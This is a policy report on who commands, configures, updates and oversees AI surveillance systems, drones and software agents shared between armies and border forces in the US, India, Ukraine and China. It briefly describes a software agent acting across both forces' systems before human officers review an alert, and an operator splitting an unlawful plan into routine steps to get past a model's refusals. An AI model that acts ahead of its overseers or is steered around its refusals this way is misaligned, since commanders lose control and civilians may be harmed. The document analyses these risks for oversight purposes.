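# Command and oversight of AI systems that work alongside military and paramilitary forces

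## Command, control and oversight, and where AI systems enter

Command and oversight of AI systems in security forces concern who may direct the systems, who answers for what they do, and who outside the forces may examine the result. Both get harder where an army and an armed border or police force operate in the same area, because the two usually answer to different ministers and inspectors and operate under different laws. The systems range from surveillance towers that detect people in camera images to drones, counter-drone weapons, and software that plans tasks on its own.

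On an ordinary night on a land border, a border agency's tower might detect movement two kilometres away, and its software might label the shape a person. An army unit is closer than any border patrol, and each force has a small drone that could investigate. Somebody has to decide which drone to send, who watches the video, and what to do if it shows a rifle or a family with children. The border agency has the tower and the legal power to stop people crossing, but the army has the nearer drone, and neither force's duty officer can give the other an order.

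### Who may give which order

The U.S. Army's *Operational Terms*, a dictionary of terms from Army doctrine and the joint doctrine shared by all US services, defines command as the lawful authority a commander holds over subordinates "by virtue of rank or assignment". Command and control means using that authority over the forces placed under a commander to carry out a mission. The chain of command is the line of superiors through which orders pass down and reports pass up. The border scene has two such chains, and they may have no common superior below the head of government.

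Forces often lend each other units, but the lender seldom wants to give up all authority over them. Doctrine therefore divides authority into parts. The table shows how the main parts apply to a drone team that one force lends to another.

| Relationship | What it covers | With a borrowed drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | Organising and employing the force, assigning tasks, setting objectives, giving the direction the mission needs | The borrower can give the team a new mission or pair it with a patrol |
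| Tactical control | Detailed direction of movements for an assigned task | The borrower can send the drone to a particular ridge and call it back |
| Administrative control | Administration and support | Whoever holds it, normally the lender, looks after pay, equipment, training and discipline |
| Supporting relationship | Help from a force that stays under its own commander | The borrower asks for a flight, and the team's own commander orders it |

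Operational control does not by itself include authority over logistics, discipline, internal organisation or unit training, according to a U.S. Army summary of command relationships. Tactical control is narrower and gives no power to change a unit's structure or direct its supplies, but according to the same summary it is enough to direct the application of force within the assigned task, which can include shooting.

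Support is a looser relationship, but under the joint definition a force still gives it because a directive requires it. Between two ministries, support normally starts with a request, which someone in the helper's own chain of command then turns into an order. US troops who help the border agency on the Mexican border work this way.

Most of these definitions come from *The Joint Force*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Capstone Series* lists among the foundational texts of US doctrine. The *Capstone Series* also describes doctrine as official advice and places the commander's judgment above it in all situations. The definitions therefore show how US forces expect to divide authority, but they are not proof of how a given pair of commanders divided it. NATO uses different terms. Its supreme commander in Europe traditionally receives "operational command", which the NATO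 Joint Warfare Centre (2024) describes as covering the deployment of units and the reassignment of missions and forces. An authority with "operational" in its name may therefore not have the same scope in both systems.

Unity of command means that all the forces on a task operate under one responsible commander with the authority to direct them. Unity of effort means that they coordinate towards common objectives even though they belong to different commands or organisations. An army and a border agency under separate ministers can normally achieve only unity of effort. Joint Staff J7, the part of the US Joint Staff that trains joint task force headquarters, advises them that unity of effort with other agencies is an essential complement to unity of command. It also warns that command relationships with military partners should not rest solely on personal relationships, because units rotate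 in and out. In the border scene, if the tower crew and the army unit cooperate well because two officers trust each other, that cooperation may end when one of them rotates out.

### Soldiers and border guards

One reason not to put an army and a border force under one commander is that they have different purposes. An army exists to fight other armed forces, while a border force exists to enforce the law on people who are mostly not enemies, such as travellers, migrants, smugglers and farmers looking for lost cattle.

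Paramilitary forces fall between the two. The US definition covers armed forces or groups that are distinct from a country's conventional military but resemble it in organisation, equipment, training or mission. This includes militias without government backing. In border security, the term has the narrower meaning of an armed force organised like a military but outside the regular armed forces, usually under an interior ministry. It can include armed border guards, although some countries class theirs as police. The United States treats its border agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP), as civilian law enforcement.

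Soldiers also answer to a defence minister, while border guards typically answer to an interior or home affairs minister. Each minister has a budget to defend and answers to a separate legislative committee. In an armed conflict, the law allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters because they are enemy fighters. Border guards work under police powers and human rights law, which restrict lethal force to grave and immediate threats. An army helping at a border in peacetime generally comes under that stricter law, regardless of its training.

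Training shapes the terms a force uses. In US Army usage, to "clear" an area is to eliminate all enemy forces in it, and to identify a target is to classify an object as friend, neutral or enemy. A border guard needs to distinguish between people who have papers, are lost, want asylum or have committed an offence. Detection software built around one force's categories may therefore serve the other force badly, even if it detects accurately.

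### What makes oversight separate

Oversight is review of a force by people outside its chain of command. A colonel who checks a captain's work is exercising command, however strict the check. A review counts as oversight only if the person under review cannot give orders to the reviewer and the two share no superior who can quietly end the review.

Several kinds of body meet that test to different degrees. The minister at the head of a force's own chain of command does not count as an outsider, but the other force's minister does, and can refuse consent or withdraw equipment. A legislative committee can call witnesses and cut funding. An inspector can demand records, but is only partly separate if the inspector's office is inside the ministry it inspects, although a right to report directly to the legislature helps. Regulators have a narrower power that is sometimes more restrictive. An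 aviation authority, for instance, may decide whether a drone can fly in the same airspace as passenger aircraft at all. Courts act only after somebody has brought a case, but their orders are binding.

Writers on military AI often use "oversight" in another sense. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an essay for the US National Defense University, assign "oversight functions" to the designers who write a system's basic logic, the commanders who set its mission and limits, and the field supervisors who can override it. All of these people build or run the system, so their checks are internal controls. These checks are useful, but a force could have all of them in working order and still face no outside scrutiny.

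### Four kinds of AI system

Military doctrine already allows one commander to borrow equipment from another. Under the Army's summary, tactical control can apply to a "military capability" as well as to forces, and *Operational Terms* describes a collection asset as a system, platform or capability that supports, is assigned to, or is attached to a particular commander. Under these definitions, a tower can have much the same relationship to a commander as a platoon does, but what the borrowing commander actually gets depends on the kind of system.

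**Sensors with detection software.** The tower in the scene combines a camera or radar with a model that has learned patterns from many labelled images. The model uses these patterns to give each new image a label and a score, such as "person, 0.8", and the tower raises an alert when the score is above a chosen threshold. If the threshold is too low, patrols go out after deer, and if it is too high, the tower misses people. When the tower misses someone, the operator sees an empty screen and has no reason to doubt it.

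**Platforms that merge data** take reports from towers, drones, patrols and databases and work out which of them concern the same object. They usually produce a common operating picture, a display shared by all connected units. The US joint definition calls for a single identical display, while the Army's allows displays tailored to each user's needs and built on common data. This difference matters when two forces have different legal powers, because the border agency may hold personal records that the army has no right to see. A merging error also spreads further than a sensor error. If the platform wrongly links the walker on the ridge to last week's report of an armed smuggler, every connected unit will see the walker as an armed smuggler.

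**Machines that move or fire** include drones, ground vehicles and counter-drone systems, which detect, track, jam or destroy other people's drones. US doctrine defines an unmanned aircraft as one that carries no operator and can fly with or without remote control by a human. An unmanned aircraft *system* also includes the equipment, network and personnel needed to control the aircraft. A force that lends an aircraft without the crew or the network provides very little, but if it lends the whole system, it also puts its own people at another force's disposal.

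**Software agents.** An agent is an AI program that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human input. If asked to find out what moved near the tower, it might search the recorded images, check the patrol schedule, request a drone flight and draft the report. Because it has no body, nobody sees it cross from one force's systems into the other's. If it has login rights to both, it can send a request to the army's drone desk before either duty officer has read the alert.

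In the border scene all four could act within a minute, and each would take the previous one's output as its starting point.

### In the loop and on the loop

The usual shorthand for human control distinguishes between a human "in the loop" and a human "on the loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts while a person watches and can stop it. If the operator doesn't respond, the machine therefore takes no action in the first case but continues in the second.

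The shorthand is misleading when people apply it to a whole machine. Annett and Giordano argue that autonomy belongs to particular functions, and that anyone who calls a system autonomous should state which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in practice. The drone in the scene might choose its own route, need approval to take off, and be unable to fire, while the tower needs no approval to detect.

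On this basis they would give more freedom to functions that gather intelligence or classify sensor data, and require immediate human evaluation and approval for choosing and engaging targets. This is a sensible starting point, but the two groups of functions are not fully separate, because a person who approves an engagement usually relies on the sensor and the platform to identify the target. If these have already misidentified a shepherd as an armed man, the approver will make the same mistake.

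Time is also limited. Suppose a counter-drone system detects an unknown drone one kilometre away, approaching at 20 metres a second. The drone will arrive in 50 seconds. If the supervisor needs 20 seconds to understand the alert, 30 remain to ask the other force whether the drone is theirs. Annett and Giordano accept that human involvement takes time but argue that the delay allows better discernment. They offer no measurements of either, so their essay cannot show when the delay stops being worthwhile. The phrase "human in the loop" also doesn't specify which force the human belongs to, and with two chains of command that has to be settled before the alert comes.

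### How a machine differs from an attached platoon

A borrowed AI system differs from a borrowed platoon in three ways, so writing down the command relationship is not enough.

*A machine cannot be relied on to recognise an unlawful order.* Soldiers in many armed forces have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. They do not always do so, but a platoon has about thirty people, any of whom may refuse. Soldiers are liable for their own crimes, and command responsibility also makes superiors liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish. The tower's detection model only labels shapes, so it cannot refuse an order. A software agent built on a language model may decline some instructions, but its refusals depend on its training and the wording of the request, and an operator can split an unlawful plan into steps that each look routine. Annett and Giordano go further and claim that AI systems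 cannot yet accurately interpret intent or weigh consequences morally, but they do not test this claim, and it could soon be out of date. A commander needs to know only whether the machine's refusal is dependable enough to count as a safeguard, and it does not count as one without tests of exactly that.

*People fix most of a machine's conduct beforehand, through its settings.* US doctrine expects a commander to state an intent, a short account of the purpose and the desired result, so that subordinates can act sensibly without further orders when the plan breaks down. A platoon leader who finds a family where the briefing promised smugglers can work out what the commander would want. A drone has its permitted area, its list of object types, its alert threshold and the responses someone enabled. Human units also work under advance restrictions, such as no-fire areas and the status that tells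 air defence crews when they may engage, but the crew can still notice that the situation no longer fits the rule. With a machine, the person who chose the settings has already made much of the decision, perhaps weeks earlier and in the other force. The US definitions of operational, tactical and administrative control do not mention software, so it is unclear whether changing an alert threshold counts as directing an operation or maintaining equipment.

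*An update can change an AI system overnight.* Platoons change more slowly, through training, new leaders and fatigue, and the people who work beside them tend to notice. Between one shift and the next, a new version of a detection model can change what every tower on a border classifies as a person. The update may also bypass the borrowing commander. The lending force remains responsible for unit training even under operational control, and the Army recognises separate "technical channels", a chain of authority for technical tasks on the defence department's networks. Neither rule was written with a borrowed AI system in mind, but under either, an update could be made without going through the officer directing the drone. Annett and Giordano want systems to feed a continuous archive of what they did, how they reached their decisions and what their operators entered. For a system that two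 forces share, the archive would also need to record the software version and settings in use at each moment. Otherwise, an investigator who tests a tower the next morning may be testing different software or settings from those that raised the alert.

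## How control of security forces is divided between the military and the interior ministry

In the border example, neither duty officer could give the other an order. Governments can change that by changing who assigns the troops' tasks, disciplines them, pays them or investigates them, and they need not change all four at once. Control over drones and software is harder to trace because many of the laws and agreements were written before these systems existed, and often the only clue is who owns the equipment.

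### Two chains, with the army in support

The United States keeps its military and civilian chains of command separate on the Mexican border. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the civilian ministry that includes US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), leads the mission. US Northern Command, the military headquarters for the defence of North America, supports it. According to the command's *DoD Support to U.S. Border Security*, soldiers operate vehicle-mounted surveillance cameras along known crossing routes and report suspicious activity to CBP, but do not take part directly in civilian law enforcement.

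Joint Task Force-Southern Border (JTF-SB) has run this support since 14 March 2025. U.S. Northern Command wanted a single task force for the military's border work, most of which had belonged to Joint Task Force-North. Joint Task Force-North began as a counterdrug unit in 1989, and U.S. Northern Command closed it in 2026. National Guard and Reserve units sent at DHS's request also came under JTF-SB. U.S. Northern Command announced at the time that more than 9,600 service members, already deployed or approved to deploy, would report to the new task force or support it.

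The task force's headquarters staff changes often. *Joint Task Force-Southern Border marks one year of success* (Hewitt, 2026), an Army account of the first year, records that the 10th Mountain Division set up the headquarters at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, and handed it to the 101st Airborne Division in October 2025. The 1st Armored Division took over on 29 May 2026, according to the Department of War, as the US government now calls its defence department. CBP has dealt with three division headquarters in under fifteen months. The Joint Staff's trainers had this kind of turnover in mind when they warned against relying on personal relationships.

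The task force acts on requests from DHS and on orders from the president. DHS has asked for military help at the border for roughly twenty years, and some of the current support still depends on requests. For example, a crisis response force with its own helicopters, engineers and military police deploys only when CBP requests it. But in January 2025 the president also ordered the military to help secure the border, which Northern Command describes as "a new and different mission". A CBP chief may therefore receive military help without having asked for it, and cannot order more. In a relationship called direct support, however, the helping unit may answer another force's requests without sending each one up its own chain of command. A military police battalion had this relationship with CBP's Yuma sector headquarters in 2025.

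Official statements also describe the goal as "full operational control" of the border. The phrase comes from a 2006 border security law, in which it means preventing all unlawful entries rather than commanding forces. Neither JTF-SB nor CBP has operational control over the other in the sense used by military doctrine.

Each department disciplines its own people, soldiers under military law and agents under civil service rules. Each also pays its own people and has its own investigators and inspector general. The cost of an operation, however, can shift between departments. US law generally requires a civilian agency to repay the military for this kind of help, but waives repayment when the work gives the troops something close to training. Hewitt lists better readiness for war among the mission's results, and that claim could affect whether the military is repaid.

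Drones mostly stay under the control of the agency that owns them. By Hewitt's count, Joint Task Force-Southern Border flew 220 unmanned missions in its first year, compared with nearly 1,600 aerial observation flights, and soldiers at Fort Bliss in Texas printed parts for their own drones. The task force also calls itself a proving ground for new drones, counter-drone equipment and sensors, so the military is testing unproven systems in an area where CBP leads. Control of cameras is mixed because many of the surveillance trucks that soldiers have operated belong to CBP. A soldier may be watching a screen whose software and settings come from another ministry.

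JTF-SB can act against drones and people as well as monitor the border. Vincent (2026), in *Task force says drone threats on US-Mexico border increasingly linked to human*, reports that the task force's commander counted at least 378 drones between 22 August and 22 September 2026. The detections led to 75 "turn-backs", 15 "engagements" and one capture. If those categories don't overlap, about 287 detections ended in none of the three. These are the task force's own figures, and the commander did not explain how his staff decided which drones were hostile. The task force's equipment includes handheld jammers and a laser, the type of weapon involved in the 2026 incidents in Texas. Soldiers may also apprehend people in the national defense areas, strips of border land that count as military installations.

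### Army operations, home ministry administration

India's interior ministry, the Ministry of Home Affairs, administers the Assam Rifles, but in practice the Army directs the force's operations. The Assam Rifles guard the 1,643-kilometre border with Myanmar and fight insurgents in India's north-east. The ministry's *Annual Report* (2024) lists the force under the ministry, with 47 battalions and an authorised strength of 66,411.

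The Pioneer's *Assam Rifles may fall within MHA ambit* reported in 2020 that India's home ministry had administrative control of the Assam Rifles and the defence ministry had operational control. Indian Masterminds, a news site on public service, still described the Army as having operational control in 2026. However, Union of India's *Section 5 in The Assam Rifles Act, 2006* (2006) gives direction and control to "the Central Government", and command to a Director-General whom that government appoints, by custom an Army lieutenant general. The section does not give the Army operational control, so the government could presumably move it by an executive decision. That decision would not be quick. When judges pressed the government in 2020 to settle the question, their order called on both ministers, both ministries' top officials, the Army chief and the Director-General to cooperate.

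Discipline is also divided within the Assam Rifles. The Act, as published in The Gazette of Meghalaya (2008), gives the force its own courts. But Union of India's *Section 3 in The Assam Rifles Act, 2006* (2006) excludes officers and soldiers on loan from the regular Army, who remain under Army law. An Army officer who orders a drone flight and the Assam Rifles operator who flies it could therefore face different courts over the same mistake. Members of the force can also receive either Army or police gallantry medals, and between January 2023 and March 2024 they received eight Army medals and three police ones.

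*Dual Control In Assam Rifles*, a Rau's IAS guide for civil service exam candidates and so a weak source, says India's home ministry pays for the force's salaries and infrastructure while the Army handles deployment and postings. It also calls the Assam Rifles the only Indian paramilitary force under dual control, which overlooks the Border Security Force in Kashmir.

Outside investigators have had trouble establishing which authority to approach about the Assam Rifles. In July 2004 the state of Manipur appointed a commission of inquiry, and the commandant of the 17th Assam Rifles went to court to argue that a state had no power to do so. *Col. Jagmohan Singh And Ors. vs The State Of Manipur And Ors* (Biswas, 2005) shows that such a dispute can start before any questions about the conduct itself are answered. Parliament has the same difficulty in a milder form. Lokmat Times reports that its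 home affairs committee called home ministry officials to explain how the Assam Rifles function, after the killing of more than a dozen civilians in Nagaland had put the force in the news. Those officials could speak for pay, recruitment and equipment, but operational orders came from the defence ministry.

New surveillance equipment for the Assam Rifles has come through the home ministry, which has administrative control of the force. The ministry's report mentions two pilot stretches of "hybrid" surveillance on the Myanmar border, each one kilometre long, which the Assam Rifles was assigned to build. The report does not state who sets the alarms, so the Army and the ministry could each claim that decision.

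Command of the Border Security Force (BSF) depends on where its troops are deployed. The force belongs to the home ministry and guards India's recognised borders with Pakistan and Bangladesh under its own commanders. On the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir, it is under the Army's operational control, as a home minister confirmed in a written answer to parliament (Lok Sabha, *Violation of Ceasefire*, 2012). The BSF holds 143 kilometres of that line together with the Army and guards 6,386 kilometres of international border (Border Security Force, 2025). BSF personnel remain under the force's own Act and courts in both places.

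The same parliamentary answer shows that the split affects how incidents and deaths are reported. For the Line of Control, the minister counted "ceasefire violations" (51 in 2011) and deaths among "security personnel". For the international border in the same region, he counted "firing incidences" (11 in 2011) and deaths among BSF personnel. A member of parliament could not tell from these figures how many BSF troops had died under Army command. India also protests to Pakistan through two channels, one between the armies' directors of military operations and one between the heads of the border forces.

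### Who controls the BSF's new machines

The BSF's first "drone squadron" raises the question of how far the Army's authority reaches. Officials described the squadron in July 2025, after that May's fighting with Pakistan. According to The Pioneer's *BSF raises 'drone squadron' for Indo-Pak border post-Operation Sindoor* (2025), teams of two or three people would fly reconnaissance, surveillance and attack drones from selected border posts, directed by a control room at the BSF's western headquarters in Chandigarh. A team in Jammu would therefore take direction from Chandigarh, regardless of what the neighboring Army brigade was doing.

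That works while the two forces do separate jobs, but the officials also wanted the squadron for "hot war". The BSF and the Army were side by side in the May fighting. On 10 May, a Pakistani drone dropped explosives on a BSF post and killed two BSF personnel and an Army soldier stationed with them. In another such battle, an Army commander might expect the attack drones to fit his plan, but their crews would still be connected to Chandigarh.

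The other, much larger project is the "Smart Border", which Amit Shah, the home minister, announced on 22 May 2026. It is to run along roughly 6,000 kilometres of the frontiers with Pakistan and Bangladesh and be in place within about a year. *Govt announces Smart Border push for frontier security* (Singh, 2026) describes cameras that sort people, animals, vehicles and drones, along with radars, buried sensors and patrolling drones. These would send their data to central command centres, where software would discard false alarms, predict infiltration routes and alert the nearest BSF post. The timetable is ambitious, because pilots of the programme it expands, the Comprehensive Integrated Border Management System, had by 2024 covered only two five-kilometre stretches in Jammu and 61 kilometres in Assam.

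The Smart Border belongs to the home ministry. Outlook India's *Amit Shah Unveils ‘Smart Border’ Plan* describes the BSF working with state police, district administrations and local revenue officials, and does not mention the Army. Four days after the announcement, Shah told BSF troops in Rajasthan about a security grid made up of the BSF, the Army, border residents and local administration. He said the four must work jointly but did not say which of them would give the orders. The official release, Ministry of Home Affairs' *Union Home Minister and Minister of Cooperation Shri Amit Shah interacts* (2026), also reports his promise that work on new anti-drone systems would begin within six months. These would add to the 23 already on the western border, which the BSF uses to jam drones, feed them false positions or take over their controls.

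No public document appears to settle whether the Army's operational control extends to the drone squadron or the Smart Border. The question may seldom come up in peacetime, because the Smart Border as announced probably leaves out the Line of Control, where the Army is in charge. Its announced length of 6,000 kilometres is close to the BSF's own 6,386, while adding the Line of Control and the rest of the frontier with Pakistan would bring the total above 7,400. Still, the BSF's drones can fly from one zone to the other, and a command centre in Jammu could have feeds from both. An order stating who may direct a BSF drone on the Line of Control, and who may change its settings, would resolve the question, but no such order is public.

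### Wartime subordination in Ukraine

In wartime, Ukraine places its interior ministry's forces under the army's control. The State Border Guard Service was a military organisation after independence in 1991, and a single post had to be able to repel two enemy platoons. A 2003 law made it a law enforcement agency on the European model. Savchuk (2025), who teaches tactics at the service's academy, suspects in *Retrospective of the Involvement of the State Borderguard Service of Ukraine* that this change was a mistake and one reason the border was weak in 2014. According to Khomyshyn and Sakhryn (2025), in *Administrative and Legal Foundations of the Activities of the State Border Guard*, the service is still both a military formation and a law enforcement agency.

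In wartime, Ukraine's border guard units come under the command of the armed forces, according to MilitaryLand's *Border Guards*, part of an online catalogue of Ukrainian units. The National Guard, a military force under the interior ministry, also comes under armed forces command during martial law, according to MilitaryLand's *National Guard*. The Encyclopedia of Ukraine dates the National Guard's transfer to February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion.

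Control of border guards is transferred unit by unit, although on paper the arrangement looks like a single chain. Savchuk writes that border guards are usually put under the operational control of a particular brigade or battalion commander, who may belong to the army or to the National Guard. A border unit can therefore be under another interior ministry force that is itself under the army. The border service also keeps its police work, which under martial law includes restricting movement near the frontier, searching homes without a court order in some emergencies, and stopping men of military age from leaving the country.

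Savchuk describes friction between the border guards and the army, whose staffs reach combat decisions by different methods. He says the headquarters of border detachments are not ready to work as brigade or battalion staffs, and their troops receive tasks they cannot do well. In September 2025, more than three years into the full-scale war, he called for policy documents to set out a common understanding of what operational subordination of border units means, among other remedies. He gives no figures or individual cases, so the scale of the problem is hard to judge, but as an insider at the border guard academy he has little reason to invent it.

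Some critics would change the division itself. Tyshchuk proposes creating separate Border Defense Forces within the armed forces for the east and south, and leaving the present service under the interior ministry in the west. The military would then no longer have to borrow border units where doing so causes the most trouble, but the country would have two border forces with different legal powers.

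Ukraine's interior ministry continues to build and pay its forces while the army uses them. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s National Guard Forms New Khartiia Corps* reports that the ministry announced the National Guard's Khartiia Corps, which has five brigades and a commander drawn from one of them. Discipline is more uniform than in India. The armed forces' disciplinary statute also covers border guards and National Guard troops. The State Bureau of Investigation, which is outside both ministries, handles alleged crimes by members of all these forces, so it could question everyone in a mixed crew after a strike.

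Both forces have their own drone units. The National Guard's Lasar's Group flies heavy bombers at night. Phoenix, a border guard unit, has taken part in the Drone Line, a programme begun in 2025 to expand selected drone units from several forces. The commander with operational control can choose the sector and the mission. The aircraft and their software may come from the unit's own ministry, the defence ministry or private donors, and no published rule appears to specify who must approve a software change while the unit is on loan. Ukrainian crews constantly adapt their drones, and in practice the people who make the changes probably often decide.

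### One chain under China's military commission

On 1 January 2018, China permanently ended its interior ministry's authority over the People's Armed Police, its main paramilitary force. The force, which guards important sites, suppresses riots and fights terrorism, had answered both to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and to the cabinet through the Ministry of Public Security. It now answers to the Commission alone. The China Coast Guard, previously under a civilian maritime agency, became part of the People's Armed Police on 1 July 2018.

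China's People's Armed Police Law, revised in 2020, confirms that the force is under the unified leadership of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission. The Coast Guard Law of 2021 defines the coast guard as part of the Armed Police, makes it responsible for law enforcement at sea, and requires it to carry out defence operations on the Commission's orders. A coast guard crew can therefore switch from inspecting fishing boats to a military task without a transfer of authority.

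Civilian officials still depend on the Armed Police, but they no longer share command of it and have to request its help through set procedures. The reform also left some border work outside the single chain of command, because the public security ministry's border defence troops left the Armed Police in 2018 and became ordinary police. China's land borders therefore still have soldiers and police who report to different superiors.

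Discipline and investigation follow the chain of command. The Armed Police has its own supervisory commissions, which sit under one belonging to the Central Military Commission. These commissions don't meet the test for oversight set out earlier, because they share a superior with the people they review. Government departments and citizens may also supervise the force when it does police work, and anyone may report misconduct. The state budget pays for the force, but authority over its drones and software presumably follows the chain of command too. No published rule specifies which office can configure or stop them. A single chain of command reduces both the number of people who can give a machine conflicting instructions and the number who can object.

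### One commander with two legal statuses

US National Guard troops normally serve under a state governor, but the president can call them into federal service, and state and federal troops may work together at a disaster or a large public event. Federal law allows one officer, called a dual-status commander, to command both groups if the president authorises it and the governor consents. The defence authorisation act for 2012 made this the usual arrangement when both groups support civil authorities at the same time.

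A National Guard officer with dual status also commanded both Guard and active-duty troops in Operation Winter Freeze, which helped the Border Patrol near the Canadian border over the winter of 2004 to 2005.

A single commander passes the governor's orders to state troops and the president's orders to federal troops, but the two chains of command stay separate. The commander may not use state authority to command federal troops, or federal authority to command state troops, and usually has a deputy for each side. If the two governments want incompatible things, the commander must refer the matter back to them. The chains are kept separate because federal law keeps federal troops out of most law enforcement but does not restrict Guard troops under a governor in the same way.

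Discipline, pay and investigations depend on whether a soldier is serving in state or federal status. State troops come under their state's military code, and federal troops under federal military law. The mix of state and federal funding varies because the federal government pays for some Guard duty that governors still command. Drones make it harder to keep state and federal roles separate. If a state crew may follow a suspect's car for the police and a federal crew may not, the headquarters must always know which crew is flying and who receives the video. Software that merges both feeds could undo the separation that the dual-status commander is supposed to protect. Dual status also gives the commander no authority over the civilian agency involved. At the Canadian border, for example, the Border Patrol kept its own chain of command.

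### Control that changes with the task

At sea, the United States passes control from one service to another during an operation. The Coast Guard is an armed force, but it can make arrests and in peacetime belongs to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The Navy belongs to the defence department, whose rules bar sailors from taking part in searches and arrests unless a law allows it. Many of the ships that find drug smugglers are the Navy's, so federal law provides for Coast Guard teams with arrest powers to sail on naval vessels in areas where smugglers operate.

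A warship begins a counter-drug patrol under a military headquarters, because the defence department leads the detection and monitoring of drug traffic at sea. Once the crew has found a suspect boat and the task becomes interception, a Coast Guard commander takes tactical control of the ship and directs its movements for the boarding. The Coast Guard team searches the boat and makes any arrests. Tactical control then returns to the military headquarters. The Navy keeps the ship and pays its crew throughout, and each service disciplines its own members.

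Northern Command has used ships in this way for the border mission. It sent the destroyer USS Gravely, with a Coast Guard team on board, in March 2025 and replaced it with USS Cole in June. It has not published a log of when tactical control changed hands on those voyages.

Control of a drone launched from the ship would normally pass to the Coast Guard along with control of the ship. The Coast Guard commander could ask for the drone to fly over the suspect boat as part of directing the boarding, but here too the doctrine does not cover software settings. Of the six arrangements, this one comes closest to resolving the problem in the border scene, because both services know beforehand which event transfers control and what is transferred. It also depends on having enough time for a radio call and an acknowledgement. A chase at sea can last for hours, while the counter-drone crew described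 earlier had 50 seconds.

In the table, "unpublished" means that no public rule appears to give the answer.

| Case | Assigns tasks | Disciplines | Pays | Investigates | Controls drones and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTF-SB and CBP | Each force's own chain; CBP can request military help | Each force its own members | Each department its own staff; repayment for support varies | Each department's investigators and inspector general | The owner, though soldiers also operate CBP cameras |
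| Assam Rifles | Army | The force's own courts; Army law for soldiers on loan | Home ministry | Internal inquiries; a commandant contested a state's power to inquire | Home ministry backs the surveillance pilots; authority over settings unpublished |
| BSF on the Line of Control | Army | BSF, under its own Act | Home ministry | BSF inquiries and courts | Unpublished; on the international border, BSF headquarters in Chandigarh directs the drone squadron |
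| Ukraine's border guards and National Guard | The army or National Guard commander with operational control | Own superiors, under the armed forces' disciplinary statute | Interior ministry | State Bureau of Investigation for alleged crimes | Operational commander for missions; software changes unpublished |
| China's Armed Police and Coast Guard | Central Military Commission | The force, under military discipline | State budget | Supervisory commissions inside the military chain | Presumably the same chain; details unpublished |
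| US dual-status commander | Governor for state troops, president for federal troops, through one officer | State or federal military law, by status | State or federal funds, by status | State or federal authorities, by status | Follows the status of the crew; shared software unpublished |
| US Navy ship with a Coast Guard team | Military headquarters for the patrol, Coast Guard for the boarding | Each service its own members | Each service its own members | Each service for its members; the Coast Guard for the boarding case | Navy owns them; the Coast Guard directs movements during a boarding; settings unpublished |

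## Who may task, configure, update and stop an AI system

In most of the arrangements above, it is clear who assigns a force's tasks, but no public rule specifies who may change its machines' settings or software. An officer who can send a platoon somewhere can usually also tell it what to look for and when to stop. With a machine, these powers are separate, and seven matter here: the rights to own the system, task it, set its parameters, release its weapon, update its software, hold its data and switch it off.

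### Seven rights over one machine

Parameters are settings such as a drone's permitted area or its alert threshold. An update replaces the software or the trained model. The data holder stores the recordings and decides who may see, copy or delete them.

The table applies the US definitions of control to each right. US doctrine has no list of these rights, so several entries are inferences from the nearest existing rule.

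| Right | Operational control | Tactical control | Administrative control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Not covered | Not covered | Covers care of the equipment; the lender normally keeps title |
| Task | Covered | Covered within the assigned task | Not covered |
| Set parameters | Unassigned; could count as directing the mission | Flight limits arguably covered as movement; detection settings unassigned | Unassigned; could count as maintenance |
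| Release weapon | Covered, within the law and the rules on force | Covered for the assigned task, with the same limits | Not covered |
| Update software | Probably not covered | Not covered | Probably covered, as equipment support |
| Hold data | Unassigned | Unassigned | Unassigned, apart from routine records |
| Switch off | Covers ending a mission; disabling the system unassigned | Covers calling the machine back; disabling it unassigned | Probably covers grounding it for repair |

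In a supporting relationship the helper keeps all seven rights, and the force that asked for help receives only the result.

Switching off an AI system can mean several things. A commander with tactical control can call a drone back, which ends one mission. Turning off the drone's detection model leaves it in the air with a crew watching plain video, and the US definitions do not mention this step. Grounding every drone of that type after a fault also ends the missions of units that had no part in the problem, and normally needs someone responsible for the whole fleet. An agreement also has to name who may switch the system on again, since a unit under pressure may want it back before anyone has found the fault.

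### A drone on loan for one night

Suppose CBP lends a small unarmed drone and its two-person crew to an army company under JTF-SB from 18:00 to 06:00. (Loans also go the other way, as when the military lent CBP a laser.) The company commander is to have tactical control. That is a military term and does not bind a civilian agency, so the two forces write it into a loan agreement. The rights might then fall as follows:

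- CBP owns the drone and can refuse the next loan.
- The company commander tasks it, which includes choosing the ridge it watches and calling it back.
- The agreement fixes the area and height of flight but does not mention detection settings. A CBP supervisor can change those from a maintenance console.
- Nobody holds a right to release a weapon, because the drone has none, although soldiers may act on its reports with weapons of their own.
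- CBP's technical office installs updates that the manufacturer supplies.
- CBP stores the video, and the soldiers see the live feed until morning.
- The company commander can end a flight, and CBP can ground the drone.

Shortly before the first flight, the CBP supervisor raises the alert threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 because cattle have set off false alarms all week. During the night, the drone films 200 moving shapes, 40 of them people. The counts are invented to show the arithmetic.

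| Model's score for "person" | People | Animals and other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or above | 22 | 3 |
| 0.6 to just under 0.8 | 12 | 21 |
| Below 0.6 | 6 | 136 |

The new threshold reduces the number of alerts the soldiers receive from 58 to 25, and the number of false alarms from 24 to 3. The system also detects fewer people, 22 instead of 34, so the number it misses rises from 6 to 18 and the share it detects falls from 85 per cent to 55 per cent. Only 12 of the 33 shapes in the middle band were people, or about 36 per cent, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that the shape is a person.

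An officer could have had much the same effect by ordering the crew to report only what they were sure of. The crew would have known who gave the order and when, and could have asked what to do about a faint group on the north path. The new setting gives them no such chance to ask, and there is no record of who changed it or when unless the software logs it. Although the soldiers' written tasks have not changed and no commander chose this outcome, they will send out fewer patrols and believe the ground is emptier than it is.

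The supervisor has done nothing improper. False alarms waste CBP patrols, so the agency benefits from having 21 fewer. A company commander who fears walking into an armed group might have preferred those false alarms to missing 12 more people. The loan agreement could have prevented the problem by freezing detection settings and software versions for the night unless the company commander agreed to a change. However, a freeze would also leave known faults in place until morning. Displaying the number of withheld detections would at least warn the soldiers.

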